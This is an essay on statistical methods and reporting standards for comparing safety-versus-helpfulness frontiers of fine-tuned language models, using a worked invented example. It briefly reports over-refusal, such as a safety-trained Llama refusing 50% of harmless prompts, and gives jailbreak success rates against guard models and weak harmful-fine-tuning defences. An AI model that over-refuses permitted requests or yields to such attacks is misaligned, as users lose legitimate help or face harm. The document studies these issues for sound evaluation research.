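*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) is among the few papers to report a spread across random seeds. It tries to correct models that refuse too many harmless requests after safety training. The method uses random prompts to estimate how much the training raised the scores of tokens such as "sorry" regardless of the request, then subtracts that amount while the model writes. Each frontier plotted helpfulness against safety for 12 combinations of training strength and length. For prompts about adult content,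 the average hypervolume over three seeds rose from 0.8458 to 0.9308, with a standard deviation of 0.0110 after the change.

The gain is almost eight standard deviations, but the three seeds affected only the correction, which the team applied to models it had already trained. The standard deviation without the correction was 0.0000, as expected if no model was retrained. The figures are good evidence that the choice of random prompts for the correction matters little, but they don't show how far the frontier would move if the team repeated the safety training or collected other test prompts.

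The paper's reference point is also unclear. Tran and colleagues rescaled both axes to run from 0 to 1 and give the reference point as $1-1/12$ on each. With that point, no frontier could have a hypervolume above $(11/12)^2=0.84$, but most of their values are higher and the largest is 1.08, so Tran and colleagues must have used a different point. Rescaling also usually sets 0 and 1 at the worst and best scores in the study, so one extra model with an extreme score can change the hypervolume of every method. Numbers from two papers that rescale separately are not comparable.

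### How often a method reaches a target

In multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several competing goals, search algorithms also return a different frontier on every run. Researchers there describe the results with the empirical attainment function, which involves no reference point and no interpolation. It starts from a target $z$, for instance a skill of at least 70% and a harmfulness rate of at most 10%. A frontier attains the target if one of its models meets both conditions. The team then trains the whole set of models $R$ times, and the function is the share of the $R$ frontiers that attain the target:

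$$\hat\alpha(z)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{frontier } r \text{ contains a model with } s\ge s_z \text{ and } h\le h_z\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Calculating the function for a grid of targets gives contour lines on the plot. The 50% contour is a kind of median frontier, and a team that trains the models once has about a 90% chance of reaching any given target on the 90% contour. These contours suit a developer who plans to use the method once and has minimum requirements for both skill and safety.

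In the invented example, $R$ is 1, so the function can only be 0 or 1. A attains the target above with A2. B misses it because B3 scored 69.5%, five correct exam answers too few. If the team trained all the models five times, and A attained the target in four repeats and B in two, the estimates would be 80% and 40%. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split six successes at least this unevenly, gives a p-value of 0.52. Even five successes against one would give 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. To compare the methods over all targets at once, the team can take the largest difference anywhere on the grid and check how often randomly reassigning the ten frontiers to the two methods produces a difference at least that large.

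If all five repeats use the same 300 harmful prompts, the function reflects only the training noise. To include the noise from the choice of prompts, the team also has to resample them, as in the bootstrap above.

### Keeping the best of many tries

All these methods assume that the plotted models are typical of what each training method produces. Often they are not, because a team trains several versions, tests them all and plots the best. The version with the best score is probably good and probably also lucky, and the effect of luck tends to grow with the number of versions tested. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias.

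Suppose a fine-tuning method produces models with an average harmfulness rate of 8.0%, and the true rate varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the upper end of the earlier estimates for models this safe. A team tests every model on the same 300 prompts. If the models' labels have a correlation of 0.5, the part of the sampling error that differs between models has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.7^2+1.1^2}=2.0$ points. On average, the lowest of three values from a normal distribution is 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below.

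| Seeds tried | Reported rate of the best model | Its true rate | Expected rate of a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 4.2% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

If method B had the same true distribution as A, but its inventors ran 20 seeds of B and three of A, B would look 2.1 points safer. This gap is as large as the largest one at matched skill in the invented example. The model kept from B really would be 1.5 points safer than the one kept from A, because the larger search found a safer model, but none of the 2.1 points would reflect a difference between the methods.

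The same happens on the skill axis. With the Greek study's spread of 4.4 points between seeds, the best of three runs would on average score 3.7 points above the method's mean. A frontier selects on both axes, even without tuning, because the dominance rule removes unlucky models and keeps lucky ones. A method with 20 settings on the plot therefore has an advantage over one with three. Saving checkpoints after each pass through the data also gives a method extra tries, but a smaller advantage than separate runs would, because the checkpoints resemble one another.

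Data from Guan and colleagues show how much of an apparent optimum can come from noise. They cut off each reasoning attempt at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each. On average, measured accuracy at the best-scoring cutoff was 9.03 percentage points higher than at the end of the reasoning. This advantage grew to 9.34 points when they used only 12 of the 16 answers, 9.87 with eight and 11.07 with four. The models and the reasoning were the same each time, so the growth comes from noisier measurements. The four values lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against one over the square root of the number of answers. Extending that line to unlimited answers gives an advantage of about 7 points, which suggests that about 2 of the 9 points come from selecting the cutoff with the highest measured accuracy. This is a rough extrapolation, and Guan and colleagues say only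 that 16 answers may not be enough to find the true best cutoff.

The usual remedy is to choose models on one set of prompts and report their results on another. In the invented example, the team could use 100 harmful prompts to pick its models and the other 200 to measure them. If the prompts form clusters, each cluster should go entirely into one of the two sets. Measuring on fewer prompts widens the interval, with a half-width of 3.8 points instead of 3.1 at a rate of 8%. The team should also fix the list of chosen models before seeing the results on the 200 prompts, and plot all of them, including any that turn out to be dominated, because dropping those would mean selecting on the test prompts again.

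Testing the chosen model on separate prompts corrects its reported rate, so the 4.2% in the table would become 5.3% on average. The rate would not return to 8.0%, because the good seed really did lower that checkpoint's rate. To make a claim about the method, the team has to train the chosen setting again with new seeds and report the average of those runs, excluding the run that was originally selected.

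Scoring on separate test examples doesn't make a comparison fair if the methods had different numbers of tries. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) uses an AI coding agent to search for better harnesses, the software that builds a model's prompts and processes its answers. For each of seven kinds of task, the search tried about 100 candidates on 50 examples, and the final scores came from 50 other examples. A 70% score on 50 examples has a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 points, so the best of 100 candidates could owe much of its lead to luck, and the separate test examples were necessary. A rival method that only rewrites prompts had five rounds of five candidates. The separate examples keep the search's luck out of the final scores, but they can't show what the rival would have found with 100 candidates. The main comparison is less affected by this, because the other system uses the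 same search machinery but optimises only accuracy. Mukherjee and Tanjim's method reached a hypervolume of 0.481 over accuracy, safety and token use, against 0.362 for that system.

The simplest way to make the comparison fair is to give both methods the same number of settings, seeds and checkpoints. If the runs already exist and one method has more, the team can randomly draw an equal number from the larger set. With 20 runs of one method and three of the other, it draws three of the 20, picks the best on the selection prompts, records that model's result on the test prompts, and averages over many such draws. Repeating this with one, two and three runs per draw gives a curve of the expected result against the number of runs, which also shows readers who can do only a few runs what to expect from each method.

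## What a report needs so that two frontiers can be compared

Most papers on language models report one score per model and test, with no error bar. Chandrahas calls this the dominant practice and cites two older surveys of language-technology research. Dror and colleagues found in 2018 that papers at leading venues often ignored or misapplied significance tests. Card and colleagues found in 2020 that many standard test sets were too small to detect the effects that papers claimed. Nobody seems to have counted how many fine-tuning papers report safety with an error bar or train with more than one seed.

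A report needs to show how much results vary between training runs. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to refuse harmful requests that an attacker spreads over several turns of a conversation. The paper trains the rival methods on identical data, uses 14 benchmarks and checks its lead under six judges, but its main table gives percentages with no measure of uncertainty. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version that learned from a judge model's verdicts gave safe answers 92.9% of the time, and the version that learned from a simple rule 90.4%. On Qwen3-8B the order is reversed, with 87.6% and 93.4%. Without the variation between training runs, a reader can't tell whether the reversal comes from the base model or from chance in a single run.

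When papers report uncertainty, their estimates usually cover only the checkpoints they tested, as in the resampled frontiers of Zeng and colleagues and Guan and colleagues. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a mixed-effects regression with a term for each prompt, gives 95% intervals, corrects the main tests for multiple comparisons and labels the others exploratory. A fine-tuning study could copy this analysis but would have to add a term for the training run.

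### Official guidance

In January 2026 NIST published draft voluntary practices for automated tests of language models and asked for comments. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and keeping claims within the scope of the benchmark.

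The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. The Network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, advises evaluators to report uncertainty, collect several answers per question, choose the number of questions with a power analysis, check the judge against human labels and keep full logs. The advice doesn't cover refusal tests. It also doesn't mention repeated training, because it is written for people who test finished models. A team could follow all of it and still publish a frontier with one training run per setting.

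### The items and the reasons for them

The following standard combines this guidance with what fine-tuning adds.

1. The population claimed. A report should say whether its rates describe the tested checkpoints, the method on this base model or the method on any base model, and whether the prompts are a fixed list or a sample of something larger. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of Keller and colleagues' publication, points out that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of similar questions.

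2. Runs per setting, and what the seed changed. Readers need both to compare the spreads in two papers. The number of training steps belongs here too. Fraser and colleagues note that two datasets of different sizes lead to different numbers of steps when the batch size and the number of epochs are the same, so they cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly.

3. Every run, including the failures. With all the results, readers can calculate whatever summary they need, and can see whether one run in three collapsed. A mean hides this and a best run hides more.

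4. The tuning budget of each method: how many settings, seeds and checkpoints the team tried, and on which prompts it chose among them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, a framework for testing whether safety training survives later changes to a model, gave every pair of model and attack the same 40 trials. The International Network calls tuning on the test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. This would leave 60 to 90 of 300 harmful prompts, and a half-width of 6 to 8 points at a rate of 10%, so a small safety prompt set needs a different split or a second set.

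5. The prompts actually used, their clusters and the number of answers per prompt. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, because ten of the prompts ask for political persuasion. They finished with 430 prompts instead of 440 and said so. A reader who didn't know this would compare rates from two different mixes of harm.

6. The temperature and the other generation settings. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at all the settings that users can choose, including extreme ones. The International Network adds the company that served the model, since providers may run the same model differently.

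7. The judge, and its error rates on each method's answers. Teams often borrow a figure instead. The judge in Fraser and colleagues' study had reached a kappa of 0.81 against human labels, but in tests by the makers of SORRY-Bench. Fraser and colleagues ran it at lower numerical precision, on answers from newly fine-tuned models, where its accuracy could be different.

8. Per-prompt results, in a file with one row per answer. Chandrahas' software needs only the prompt, the model and the score, with optional columns for the category and the number of the repeated answer. A fine-tuning study should add the setting and the training run. With this file, others can run paired tests and clustered intervals. If the team also releases the answers, they can apply a different judge. A team that considers the answers too dangerous to publish can still release the labels.

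9. The difference at matched skill, with an interval, and the one main comparison that the team chose before training. Hossain and colleagues use a related rule. They compare harmfulness only among models that lost at most 10% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. Such a limit is itself noisy. They used 560 questions, so a model that scores 40% has a half-width of 4.1 points, and the limit allows it to lose 4. The result also depends on the limit, because harmfulness rose further when they allowed a loss of 20%.

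### The example, rewritten

Suppose the team in the invented example trains each setting four more times with new seeds. In the table, the first number in each list is from the original example, and everything else is newly invented.

| Model | Correct answers out of 1,000, runs 1–5 | Mean skill score | Harmful answers out of 300, runs 1–5 | Mean harmfulness rate | Standard deviation between runs, points |
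|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 740, 751, 733, 724, 742 | 73.8% | 57, 50, 61, 48, 54 | 18.0% | 1.7 |
| A1 | 730, 722, 741, 746, 721 | 73.2% | 42, 47, 38, 49, 44 | 14.7% | 1.4 |
| B2 | 725, 731, 719, 704, 731 | 72.2% | 39, 34, 41, 32, 34 | 12.0% | 1.3 |
| A2 | 710, 728, 705, 724, 723 | 71.8% | 24, 31, 26, 33, 26 | 9.3% | 1.3 |
| B3 | 695, 683, 704, 698, 680 | 69.2% | 21, 17, 26, 20, 21 | 7.0% | 1.1 |
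| A3 | 680, 697, 671, 684, 688 | 68.4% | 12, 16, 11, 14, 17 | 4.7% | 0.8 |

The standard deviations are for the harmfulness rate and include the randomness of the answers. The other items fit into a second table. Its entries are also newly invented, except for the 300 prompts and the three settings.

| Item | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A against B on this base model, for requests like those in the prompt set |
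| Seeds | Each changed the order of the examples and the starting values of the adapter |
| Tuning | Three settings and five seeds per method, fixed in advance; last checkpoint only |
| Prompts | 300, in 30 categories of ten; one answer each |
| Generation | Temperature 0.7, no system prompt |
| Judge | False alarms on 3 of 100 hand-labelled harmless answers for A and 4 of 100 for B |
| Main comparison | B's harmfulness minus A's at a skill score of 71.0%: 1.8 points, 95% interval −1.0 to 4.6 |
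| Data | 9,000 safety labels and 30,000 exam results, one row each |

With the extra runs, the gap between A2 and B2 falls from 5.0 points to 2.7, because A2's first run was its safest and B2's first run was its second most harmful. At a skill score of 71.0%, A's line is at 8.2% and B's at 10.0%. The interval for this difference includes zero, so the team can't claim that A is safer at matched skill, only that B is unlikely to be safer than A by more than a point.

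### Papers that give only percentages

If a report gives the percentage of harmful answers and the number of prompts, readers can work out the count, then compute a Wilson interval and run an unpaired test. For example, *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot, on 320 harmful prompts per type of attack. Under an attack that keeps rewriting a request until the chatbot complies, 28.4% of the prompts succeeded against WildGuard and 21.3% against GuardReasoner, or 91 and 68 prompts. The unpaired interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 13.9 percentage points.

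The paired interval can't be computed from the counts alone, but they limit how narrow or wide it can be. The two guards had different outcomes on between 23 and 159 prompts. If every prompt that succeeded against GuardReasoner also succeeded against WildGuard, the number is 23 and the interval runs from 4.4 to 10.0 points. If no prompt succeeded against both, the number is 159 and the interval runs from −0.5 to 14.9 points. Guards tend to miss the same difficult prompts, so the true interval is probably closer to the first.

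When a report omits the number of prompts, readers can sometimes work it out from the rates. Ma and colleagues' table lists 22 rates at which models refused the safe prompts of XSTest, and all are multiples of 0.4%, as expected with 250 prompts. The difference between 10.0% for the original Llama model and 8.4% for one of the rival methods is therefore four prompts.

The percentages from one run do not show how much another run would differ, whether the data are clustered, how often the judge erred or how many attempts were discarded. It may also be unclear whether the scores in one table come from the same test procedure. Chandrahas notes that the table he re-analysed did not state whether its compilers had tested the competing models themselves or copied the developers' figures.

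### Frontiers from two papers

Papers on fine-tuning often use different tests, so their rates would not be comparable even if they were exact. Hossain and colleagues looked at four published defences against harmful fine-tuning and list three common ways of measuring safety. No two of the defences were evaluated using the same one of these three.

Safety tests agree only partly, so two papers could rank the same methods differently because they used different tests. When Hossain and colleagues tampered with models and measured the rise in harmfulness on StrongREJECT, its correlation with the rise on three other safety tests was 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54. Skill tests seem to agree more. When a model lost at least 10% of its MMLU-Pro score, four other skill tests also showed a loss of at least 10% in 79–89% of cases.

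An easy safeguard is for every paper to report two reference points, the base model and the same model after plain fine-tuning with no safety data. If two papers use the same base model and training data and their reference points agree within the noise, the frontiers are probably on the same scale. If the reference points disagree, subtracting them from each paper's scores removes a constant shift. But a less accurate judge also shrinks the gaps between models, and subtraction doesn't correct that. The only good solution to the shrinking is to score both papers' answers with the same judge, which requires both sets of answers to have been released.

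### What it costs

Most of the nine items require only a few lines of text or a file upload, but repeated training and hand labels are expensive. The International Network says it is an open question which items evaluators with little money should prioritize.

Fraser and colleagues answer the objection about cost by proposing fewer models and more runs. They insist on uncertainty estimates, especially in experiments used to claim that one model is safer than another or one remedy more effective. Suppose a team has a budget of 30 training runs on one base model and trains each method at three settings. The next table gives the half-width of the interval for the gap between two methods, averaged over the settings. The calculation assumes a run effect of 3 points and the 1.77-point prompt term from A2 and B2.

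| Protocol | Runs per setting | Methods within the budget | Half-width, one planned comparison | Half-width, all pairs of methods | Can the team estimate the run effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1 | 10 | 5.9 points | 9.9 points | No |
| Middling | 2 | 5 | 4.9 points | 7.0 points | Yes, from 15 pairs of runs |
| Full | 5 | 2 | 4.1 points | 4.1 points | Yes, from 6 groups of five |

The "all pairs" column divides the 5% error rate among 45, 10 and 1 comparisons. The smallest protocol is worse than it looks in the table, because the team has to take the size of the run effect from another study. The middle one seems best for a paper that surveys several methods. The full one suits a claim that a particular method beats its main rival. The full protocol's 4.1-point half-width comes mostly from the limited number of prompts, and would be 2.1 points with unlimited prompts.

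The advice to prefer five runs of one model holds for claims about that model but can be wrong for claims about a method in general. With the spreads estimated earlier from Chang and colleagues' data, averaging five runs on one base model gives a standard error of 2.9 points, while averaging one run on each of five base models gives 1.5. These are errors for single rates, and the gap between two methods may vary less across base models. Still, a team with 30 runs that wants to recommend method A in general should probably train both methods once at each of the three settings on five base models.

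### When one run is enough

Some effects are large enough to see without any of these measures. With one run per method, the confidence interval for a gap in the invented example had a half-width of 9 points, and this would be about 11 with the largest run effect that fits Fraser and colleagues' data. Ma and colleagues' training raised the average share of safe answers on Llama from 59.9% to 92.9%, a gain of 33 points. Ordinary differences between seeds would not erase that, so it would be a waste to train the model ten times just to show that the gain exists.

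The same table also shows the limits of this argument. Two of the rival methods scored 84.8% and 85.7% on Qwen, and one run each is not enough to rank them. Large gaps tend to come from comparing a trained model with an untrained one, while neighbours on a frontier are close together almost by definition. A large gap can also come from a single run that collapsed, as may have happened in the Greek reasoning study.

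A gap can also be large and real but have a different explanation. The Llama model that gained 33 points in safety also refused 50.0% of the harmless prompts on one test of excessive caution, up from 30.0%, so part of the gain may come from refusing more of everything. Hossain and colleagues cite a more serious case from a review by Casper and colleagues. Papers on defences against harmful fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers found that the best defences last only several hundred. More seeds might not have exposed this, because the attacks in the original tests may have been too weak. A team that finds a very large effect can therefore skip repeating its training runs, but it still needs to check the judge, give the rival method the same tuning and compare at matched skill.
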